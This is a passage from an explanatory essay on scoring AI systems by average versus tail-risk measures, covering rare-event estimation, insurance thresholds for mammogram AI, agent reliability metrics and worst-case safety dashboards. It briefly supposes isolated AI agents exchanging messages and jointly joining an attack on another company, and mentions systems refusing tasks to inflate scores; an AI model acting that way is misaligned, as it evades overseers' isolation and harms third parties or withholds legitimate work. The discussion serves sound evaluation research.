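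The experiments used 6,000 prompts to choose the cutoff and another 4,000 to check it. All three versions kept the toxicity of Llama 2 7B's responses below the limits. But the most extreme level tested was 90%, which leaves 600 of the 6,000 prompts in the tail. The experiments also used an existing toxicity model instead of the human raters. They therefore support the method for moderately rare, graded harms, but not for disasters that occur twice in a thousand cases.

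### Judging the estimators themselves

To compare methods for estimating rare events, researchers need cases where they already know the true probability. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used very small language models with one, two or four layers. The rare event was a particular token being a model's most likely next token. Earlier researchers had established the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, and Parulekar and Liu chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

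Two common ways to score the estimates fail when a method finds no examples and reports zero. Squared error on a log scale takes the logarithm of the estimate, and the Itakura–Saito loss divides by the estimate. Earlier work avoided this problem by adjusting the estimates using the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice.

Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite. If q is the true probability and p the estimate, the loss is

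∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−a) dt, for t from q to p

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and a controls the relative penalty for estimating too low or too high. An extra weight makes errors of the same ratio count about equally for common and rare events. At a = 1.5 and with a negligible ε, an estimate ten times too low and one ten times too high both have a weighted loss of 2.96. At a = 2, the loss is 6.70 for the low estimate and 1.40 for the high one. For both values of a, reporting the true probability gives the lowest loss.

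The best method depended on the value of *a*. Parulekar and Liu's method searches among a model's internal activations in stages, much as RARETRAP searches among prompts. When the penalties were roughly symmetric, it was the best for two of the three models and tied for the third. An older method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized more heavily. Two other methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest events.

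Parulekar and Liu suggest that a safety audit may prefer a method that overestimates. This is reasonable for choosing between existing tools, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that overestimation is an unreliable safety margin, because the size of the overestimate depends on the system and the test. It is safer to use the most accurate method available and add an explicit margin. These comparisons cover only tiny models and single tokens, so they don't show which method would be best for harmful responses from a large chatbot.

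### How the mix of test cases changes the ranking

An accurate estimate still depends on the mix of cases in the test. If the cases on which B causes losses of 400 make up 0.4% of a test instead of 0.2%, B's mean loss rises from 1.0 to about 1.8, and its expected shortfall at 99% rises from 100 to 175. A's scores stay the same, so the two systems no longer tie on the mean, even though neither system has changed.

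Puetz, Brandt and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation* for systems that predict a quantity, such as heart rate or air pollution. These systems are usually trained on many typical values and few extreme ones. To separate the effect of the test from that of the system, the researchers invented four predictors whose errors depend only on the true value. In the table, distance 0 is the average value and distance 1 is an extreme value.

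| Predictor | Error at distance 0 | Error at distance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on extremes | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Mediocre everywhere | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Good everywhere | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Specialises in extremes | 10.5 | 1.0 |

If a test contains only these two kinds of cases, the predictor that fails on extremes has the lowest mean error when extremes make up less than about 5% of the test. The predictor that is good everywhere has the lowest mean error when the share is between about 5% and 97%, and the specialist has the lowest above that. Each average is correct for its own test, but tests with different shares of extremes measure different things about the predictors.

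Puetz and colleagues gradually varied their test sets from an even spread of values to a strong concentration around typical ones. Mean absolute error and several other common scores changed with the distribution, but a "balanced" mean error kept the four predictors in the same order throughout. An evaluator calculates this balanced error by dividing the range of true values into intervals of equal width, finding the mean error in each and averaging those means.

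The difference was also large on real data. For a neural network that estimated the concentration of coarse particles in Beijing's air, the ordinary mean error was 54.7 and the balanced error was 242.1. In the most polluted conditions, the network was hardly better than always guessing the median. For estimates of a battery's state of charge, where the values were spread much more evenly, the balanced error was only 6% higher than the ordinary one.

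Balancing gives rare values more weight, but it does so by treating every interval as equally important, however often its values actually occur. It also groups cases by true value rather than by size of error, so a rare but disastrous error on an ordinary value can still have little effect on its interval's average. Because Puetz and colleagues set the range from the lowest and highest values in the test, one new extreme case can change the intervals. To estimate losses in deployment, an evaluator should weight each kind of case by its expected frequency there, as in the drug dose example.

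Tail errors also vary from one training run to another. Puetz and colleagues trained each model ten times from different random starting points and found that errors varied most in the intervals with the fewest cases. For the standard network, the rank correlation between the number of cases and the variation ranged from −0.57 to −0.95 across the nine datasets. Methods designed to improve predictions of rare values were about as unstable. A better tail score from a single training run may therefore reflect a lucky starting point, so comparing training methods requires several runs of each.

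## Whether tail scores should replace the average

For some uses of AI, the average is the right score. Suppose a company plans to use a system a million times, has priced every kind of failure correctly, and has good reason to think that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Then it cares only about the total cost. For System B, the expected total is 1,000,000. The standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of uses, so it is 18 × 1,000 = 18,000, or 1.8% of the expected total. For System A it is 3,000, or 0.3%. The company can treat B's losses of 400 as an ordinary running cost and budget for either system with little risk of a surprise.

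A tail score could mislead this company. Suppose System H causes a loss of 900 once in every 1,000 uses and no other losses. Its mean loss is 0.9 and its expected shortfall at 99% is 90, nine times A's. If the company chose A because of H's tail, it would expect to lose an extra 100,000 over the million uses. The chance that H would cause a larger total loss than A is well under 1 in 1,000.

The mean also uses every test case, requires no choice of level and is easy to combine across systems. If a product sends half of its requests to one system and half to another, its mean loss is halfway between theirs. Expected shortfall doesn't combine this way. As shown earlier, Systems A and D each have an expected shortfall of 10, but pooling them gives 14.5.

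Decision theory provides a more general defence of the mean. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as though minimising the mean of some loss. Under those conditions, someone who is indifferent between two gambles should not mind if a coin toss decides which one they get. Expected shortfall violates this, because it rates a coin toss between A and D as worse than either. On this view, someone who dreads B's worst failures should give them a loss larger than 400 and keep using the mean.

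The defence of the average assumes that each error is weighted correctly for the harm it does, that the user can absorb the losses and add them together, and that failures are independent. Any of these assumptions can be false.

### When the prices are wrong

Tail scores, like the mean, need correct harm values. If B's worst failure is assigned a harm of 400 but its true harm is 800, B's mean loss should be 1.8 instead of 1.0, and its expected shortfall at 99% should be 180 instead of 100. Both scores are wrong by the same factor, so this error is not a reason to prefer the tail score.

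In *Algorithmic Insurance*, Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021) argue that developers who tune a system to average costs take on too much tail risk. They consider systems, such as AI that looks for cancer in mammograms, that give each case a score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer cancers but raises more false alarms. As with the filter for attacks, the threshold with the lowest average cost equals the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed cancer.

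The dispute is about which costs to use in that rule. In the current version of the paper, the researchers simulated 1,000 cost scenarios for a screening service, because AI has no litigation history of its own. On average, a missed cancer costs the provider 10 times as much as a false alarm, but in the worst 5% of scenarios it costs 82 times as much. The system should therefore flag a woman whose probability of cancer is above 1/11 (9%) if the rule uses average costs, or above 1/83 (1.2%) if it uses costs from the tail.

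The table compares thresholds that maximise accuracy, those that minimise expected loss and those that minimise expected shortfall at 95%. The screening service examines 50,000 women a year, of whom 0.8% have cancer, and the diagnostic service examines 6,000, of whom 15% do. "Extra tail risk" is the amount by which a threshold's expected shortfall exceeds the lowest possible value.

| Threshold tuned for | Women flagged | Cancers caught | Extra tail risk |
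|---|---|---|---|
| Screening: accuracy | 0.01% | 1% | 77% |
| Screening: expected loss | 0.8% | 16% | 51% |
| Screening: expected shortfall | 15.9% | 67% | 0% |
| Diagnostic: accuracy | 11.9% | 61% | 297% |
| Diagnostic: expected loss | 36.8% | 86% | 74% |
| Diagnostic: expected shortfall | 71.0% | 98% | 0% |

Accuracy is a poor guide in screening, since a system that flags nobody is right 99.2% of the time. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki show that the thresholds based on expected loss and expected shortfall coincide if the losses from both kinds of error grow in the same proportion. The thresholds differ here because the loss from a missed cancer becomes much larger in the bad scenarios and the loss from a false alarm does not.

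Lowering tail risk is expensive, however. The published figures for screening imply an expected annual loss of roughly $4.5 million at the threshold tuned for expected loss and $10.9 million at the one tuned for expected shortfall. The second threshold reduces the average loss in the worst 5% of scenarios from about $33 million to $22 million. The provider would therefore lose about $6 million more per year on average to save about $11 million in one scenario out of 20.

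The researchers propose that insurers require the safer threshold as a condition of cover. Insurers could check this because the threshold is a single setting. The researchers estimate that the requirement would benefit a diagnostic provider that had tuned its system for accuracy, but would leave a screening provider that already minimised expected loss worse off, even after counting the benefits of insurance. They therefore recommend flexible contracts for firms like the screening provider.

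The threshold tuned for the tail is far better for patients. It misses about 131 of 400 cancers a year, while the one tuned for expected loss misses about 336. The expected-loss threshold looks cheap because the study counts only the provider's costs and assumes that 2% of missed cancers lead to a paid claim and the rest cost the provider nothing. If the provider had to pay $250,000, the study's base figure for a screening claim, for every missed cancer, the rule based on average costs would flag any woman whose probability of cancer was above about 0.5%. That is stricter than the threshold tuned for the tail. In this example, charging the provider for every missed cancer would protect patients more than switching from the mean to expected shortfall.

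### When losses cannot be absorbed or added

A large company can treat a loss of 400 as a running cost, but a small one may not survive it. Suppose a clinic uses an AI system 100 times a year and goes bankrupt if its losses for the year exceed 300. Its expected annual loss is 100 with either system. With System B, the chance of at least one loss of 400 is about 18%. With System A, the clinic would go bankrupt only after more than 30 failures in 100 uses, and the chance of that is less than one in ten million.

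A defender of the mean can correctly reply that bankruptcy is a loss of more than 400 for the clinic, so the clinic should use a larger number. But the right number then depends on who is using the system, and a benchmark publishes one score for every user, from a village clinic to a hospital chain. A separate figure for the tail lets the clinic see a danger that the hospital chain can ignore.

Adding losses also assumes that a gain for one person makes up for harm to another. Under B, 1% of users bear all of the loss. If the developer compensates them in full, the mean is a fair summary of what remains. But if a loss of 400 is a serious injury, money may not make up for it, and the people who benefit from B's low error rate are not the ones who were hurt.

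Expected shortfall does not fully solve this problem, because it usually ranks test cases instead of people. Suppose 100 people use System A ten times each, and 100 of those uses fail, with a loss of 10 per failure. If the failures are spread evenly, each person loses 10. If they all fall on the same ten people, each of those ten loses 100. The expected shortfall over single uses is 10 in both cases. An evaluator worried about unequal harm has to add up each person's losses first and then look at the worst-off people.

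### When failures come together

Correlation does the most damage to the argument for the mean. The standard deviation of a million uses of B is 18,000 only if the uses are independent. If the correlation between the losses of any two uses is ρ, the formula for n uses is

Standard deviation of the total = 18 × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

With a correlation of 0.0001, the standard deviation is about 181,000, or 18% of the expected total. With a correlation of 0.01, it is 1.8 million, or 180%. More uses no longer make the total predictable, because the uncertainty grows almost as fast as the total.

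AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could fail together in this way. Suppose a developer tests 1,200 of them at once and intends to keep them isolated from one another. Based on earlier tests of single agents, the estimated chance that an agent will join an attack on another company's systems is 1%.

If the agents are independent, about 12 of the 1,200 will join, and 700 joining would be practically impossible. But if they find a way to exchange messages, one agent's plan can spread to the others, and hundreds may join. Chatbots that answer separate users can't message each other, though copies of the same model can still share a flaw that makes them all fail on the same kind of request.

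Expected shortfall calculated over single uses would not reflect this danger, and neither does the mean. Suppose a service uses B 1,000 times a day. In the first case, losses of 400 are independent and about two occur each day. In the second, a fault causes a loss of 400 in every use on one day in 500, and no such losses occur on other days. A single use has a 0.2% chance of a loss of 400 in both cases, so its mean and expected shortfall are the same in both. But the average loss over the worst 1% of days is about 2,900 in the first case and about 80,000 in the second.

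To detect correlated failures, evaluators must assign losses to whole days, deployments or groups of agents, and test those as units. The mammogram study does this in part, since its scenarios cover a full year of examinations under shared costs. Such tests are expensive, especially at the scale of a thousand tests of 1,200 agents each. Most published scores, whether means or tail scores, describe single cases, so they don't estimate the losses a large deployment could cause in its worst week.

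### Objections to tail scores

The most familiar weakness of tail scores is noise, since a few cases determine the result. How serious this is depends on the system. B's expected shortfall at 99% is no noisier than its mean in relative terms, because both depend on the same ten failures. A's expected shortfall is steadier than its mean, since it would be 10 in practically any test of 1,000 cases, while the mean has a standard error of about 9.5%. Noise is a stronger objection when the losses in the tail vary widely and smaller losses are common, because the mean then draws on more information than the tail score.

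A more serious problem with tail scores is that they can be insensitive to ordinary errors. If System A failed on all 1,000 cases instead of 100, with a loss of 10 each time, its mean loss would rise from 1 to 10, but its expected shortfall at 99% would still be 10. A developer who optimised only the tail score would have no reason to fix the other 900 failures. A weighted average of the mean and expected shortfall avoids this, but someone has to choose the weights. With equal weights, A scores 5.5, the version that always fails scores 10, and B scores 50.5.

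A developer could also choose the level at which its system looks best, as the comparison of Systems B and C showed, unless the evaluator fixes the level in advance. The mean has no level, but the severity scale can change its result just as easily. B beat A on the mean once a grader wrote 40 instead of 400. The ranking by expected shortfall stays the same after that change, because B's ten worst losses average at least 25, compared with 10 for A, as long as B's two largest are scored no lower than the other eight.

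The last objection is that tail scores reward refusal. Mean loss has this problem too, as VoxParity's low risk score for an agent that mostly asked questions shows. An evaluator can reduce the problem by giving every refusal a loss, say 5, but expected shortfall is still a poor measure of excessive caution. At the 99% level, it is 5 both for a system that refuses 1% of requests and handles the rest perfectly and for a system that refuses everything, although their mean losses are 0.05 and 5.

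### A mean with a convex loss

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem suggests the compromise of keeping the mean but making the loss convex, so that each additional unit of error adds more to the loss than the last. Squared error is the standard example, and Gans (2026) uses it in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* to explain why people may rightly avoid an AI system that does well on benchmarks.

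"Jagged" describes a system that handles one task well and fails on another that looks similar. In the model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI system knows the correct answer at scattered points. Between the points, the true answer wanders at random, so the system has to estimate it from the nearest known points on either side. For a task at distance d from one end of a gap of length X, the expected squared error is

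Expected squared error = d × (X − d)/X

This is zero at the known points and largest in the middle of the gap. Its average over the gap is X/6. The user's benefit from relying on the system is 1 minus the ratio of the expected squared error to q, where q is smaller when mistakes matter more or are harder to check. Not using the system has a benefit of 0.

Gans illustrates the idea with a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the bridge, so the span at a random point is 6.8 metres long on average. In the same way, a random task is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one.

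If the two gap lengths are 2 and 8 and q is 1, the average squared error on a benchmark that counts each gap once is 5/6, or 0.83, so the system appears to have a benefit of 0.17. But users face an average squared error of 6.8/6, or 1.13, so their benefit is −0.13 and they are right not to use it. If they could tell which gap a task was in, they could use the system only in the short gaps, for an average benefit of +0.13 over all tasks.

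The choice of benchmark also affects what developers improve. Teaching the system one more answer in the middle of the long gap lowers the users' average squared error from 1.13 to 0.60, while teaching it one in the middle of the short gap lowers it only to 1.10. A benchmark that counts each gap once scores both improvements the same, because it depends only on the number of gaps.

The mean squared loss meets part of the demand for a tail-sensitive score. Squaring makes large errors count for more, and averaging over users' tasks gives long gaps their proper weight. The score doesn't require choosing a level, and it combines across groups of tasks like any other mean. If the harm from Systems A and B grows with the square of their recorded losses, the mean harm is 10 for A and 325 for B, so A is the better choice.

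But squared losses are still averaged, so frequent moderate errors can produce the same score as a rare large one. System D, with a single loss of 100 in 1,000 cases, has a mean squared loss of 10, the same as A's. Expected shortfall at 99% doesn't separate them either. A user who fears losses of 100 would need to see the largest individual losses, or a score at a more extreme level. Squaring also needs justification, since cubing the losses instead would make D's score ten times A's.

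Gans recognises that two systems can score the same on his measure of how uneven the gaps are, even though only one of them has rare, catastrophic gaps. He recommends reporting tail measures alongside means when rare, damaging failures determine whether people should adopt a system. He also recommends publishing how often a system declines to answer, because a system could otherwise look good by refusing the tasks on which it is least reliable. His model is theoretical, and he does not estimate the gaps of any real system.

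### Reporting both

An evaluator who replaces the average with a tail score can no longer detect common errors or excessive caution. Using both scores avoids these problems, but the two can conflict, and then someone has to decide which matters more.

One way to decide is to set a limit on the tail score and choose the system with the lowest mean among those that meet it. With a limit of 50 on expected shortfall at 99%, only System A qualifies out of A, B and H. With a limit of 95, H also qualifies and is chosen because its mean is lower. The limit makes the trade-off explicit, but it is a sharp cutoff, and sampling error can put a system on the wrong side. For example, B would meet the limit of 50 in about one in seven tests of 1,000 cases.

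#### Safety outside the overall score

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, takes a similar approach. AI agents can carry out tasks such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic. The Princeton study proposes twelve metrics in four groups, with each metric scored from 0 to 1.

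| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of actions, take them in the same order, and consume similar resources |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change, or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a combined score for both |
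| Safety | How often the agent respects its constraints, and how severe its violations are |

The overall reliability score is the plain average of the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because they regard violations as a "tail phenomenon" and want to treat any decline in safety as breaching a hard constraint. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a high average score. If safety were a fourth group with equal weight, a fall in its score from 1.00 to 0.99 would lower the overall score by only 0.0025.

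The safety score itself is still an average, however. A language model judges each run and labels any violation as low, medium or high in severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If a run contains several violations, only the worst counts. The score is then

Safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (mean severity of those runs)

An agent with high-severity violations in 1% of runs gets the same score, 0.99, as one with low-severity violations in 4%. The weights treat four low-severity violations as equal to one high-severity violation, even if the four are small refund errors and the one exposes a customer's private data. Scoring safety separately prevents good results elsewhere from hiding a high-severity violation, but many harmless runs can still hide it within the safety score. A count of high-severity violations would avoid this.

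The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing and working with files, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. They used 26 of the original 50 τ-bench tasks, after other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Each model attempted each task five times.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, though accuracy rose considerably. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Models became better at judging their own chances of success, but many still failed when the instructions were reworded, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An agent that always fails a task gets a perfect score for outcome consistency.

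The safety results on τ-bench were more encouraging. The newest leading models broke their constraints much less often, and most violations were of low or medium severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. But each model had only 130 conversations, five attempts at each of 26 tasks. Even if these were independent, a model with no severe violations in the test could still have a true severe violation rate of about 2%. The study therefore provides little evidence about rare severe failures, which were the reason for treating safety separately.

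#### A switch between average and worst case

Publishing both kinds of score also lets readers choose between them. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, built a public website that publishes both for the four main risks in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Code helps developers meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, but the website is an independent project and does not certify compliance.

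The project draws 1,188 test items from 19 existing benchmarks. It rewords each item in several ways and also places it in a realistic scenario, with a role for the AI system and supporting documents. Every response gets a safety score. Visitors can switch between the average of all these scores and a "worst case", which is the average of each item's lowest score.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the 18 models' worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points below their averages. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.7 Flash had almost the same average, 72.4 and 72.3, but their worst-case scores were 35.8 and 49.3. Qwen is safer for a user who might phrase a request in any of these ways.

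The ranking of the models, by contrast, hardly changed. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.99, and no model moved more than two places. SHARP's average and tail scores agreed almost as closely. A buyer could have used either score to find the safest models, but the two scores would have given very different impressions of how safe those models were.

The website's "worst case" score averages the minimums over all items, so unlike a measure of severe tail losses, it changes little when a rare disaster occurs on one item. The minimum also falls as the number of attempts rises. If a model independently gives a safe response to each of five versions of an item 90% of the time, its average is 90, but it responds safely to all five only 59% of the time. The lower figure is useful if attackers can keep rephrasing a request, but it doesn't mean that any single response is more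 dangerous than the average indicates.

Taking the minimum also gives faulty test items more influence. A person checked 96 of the rewritten items and found that 83% still tested the same harm as the original, but only 67% of those about manipulation did. If rewriting accidentally makes a request harder or easier to refuse, the minimum may depend entirely on that version, whereas an average dilutes its effect.

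Emmerson and colleagues also asked 21 volunteers to explore the website and rate how well they understood it. Seventeen felt they could tell whether they were looking at the average or the worst case, but only 10 felt they understood what the score does not represent. This is weak evidence, because the volunteers were a convenience sample and rated their own understanding, but it suggests that publishing two scores is not enough unless the publisher explains what each leaves out.

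#### Two levels of required reliability

A headline figure for an AI system's ability can depend heavily on the reliability required, as results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, show. METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete, based on estimates of how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half of the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five. In 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

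The same model therefore looks at least five times less capable when the user can tolerate only one failure in five instead of one in two. A user who needed 99% success would have to choose much shorter tasks still. If the log-odds of success fell steadily with the logarithm of task length, extrapolating from the two figures would give a 99% horizon of about four minutes or less. This is only an illustration, because METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours, and the curve may have a different shape so far from the data.

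These horizons depend on how often a model succeeds, not on how bad its failures are. A failed task counts the same whether the model stopped with an error message or deleted the user's files. Raising the requirement from 50% to 80% reduces the number of failures a user should expect, but a model with an 80% horizon of three hours could still have a loss distribution like A's or B's.
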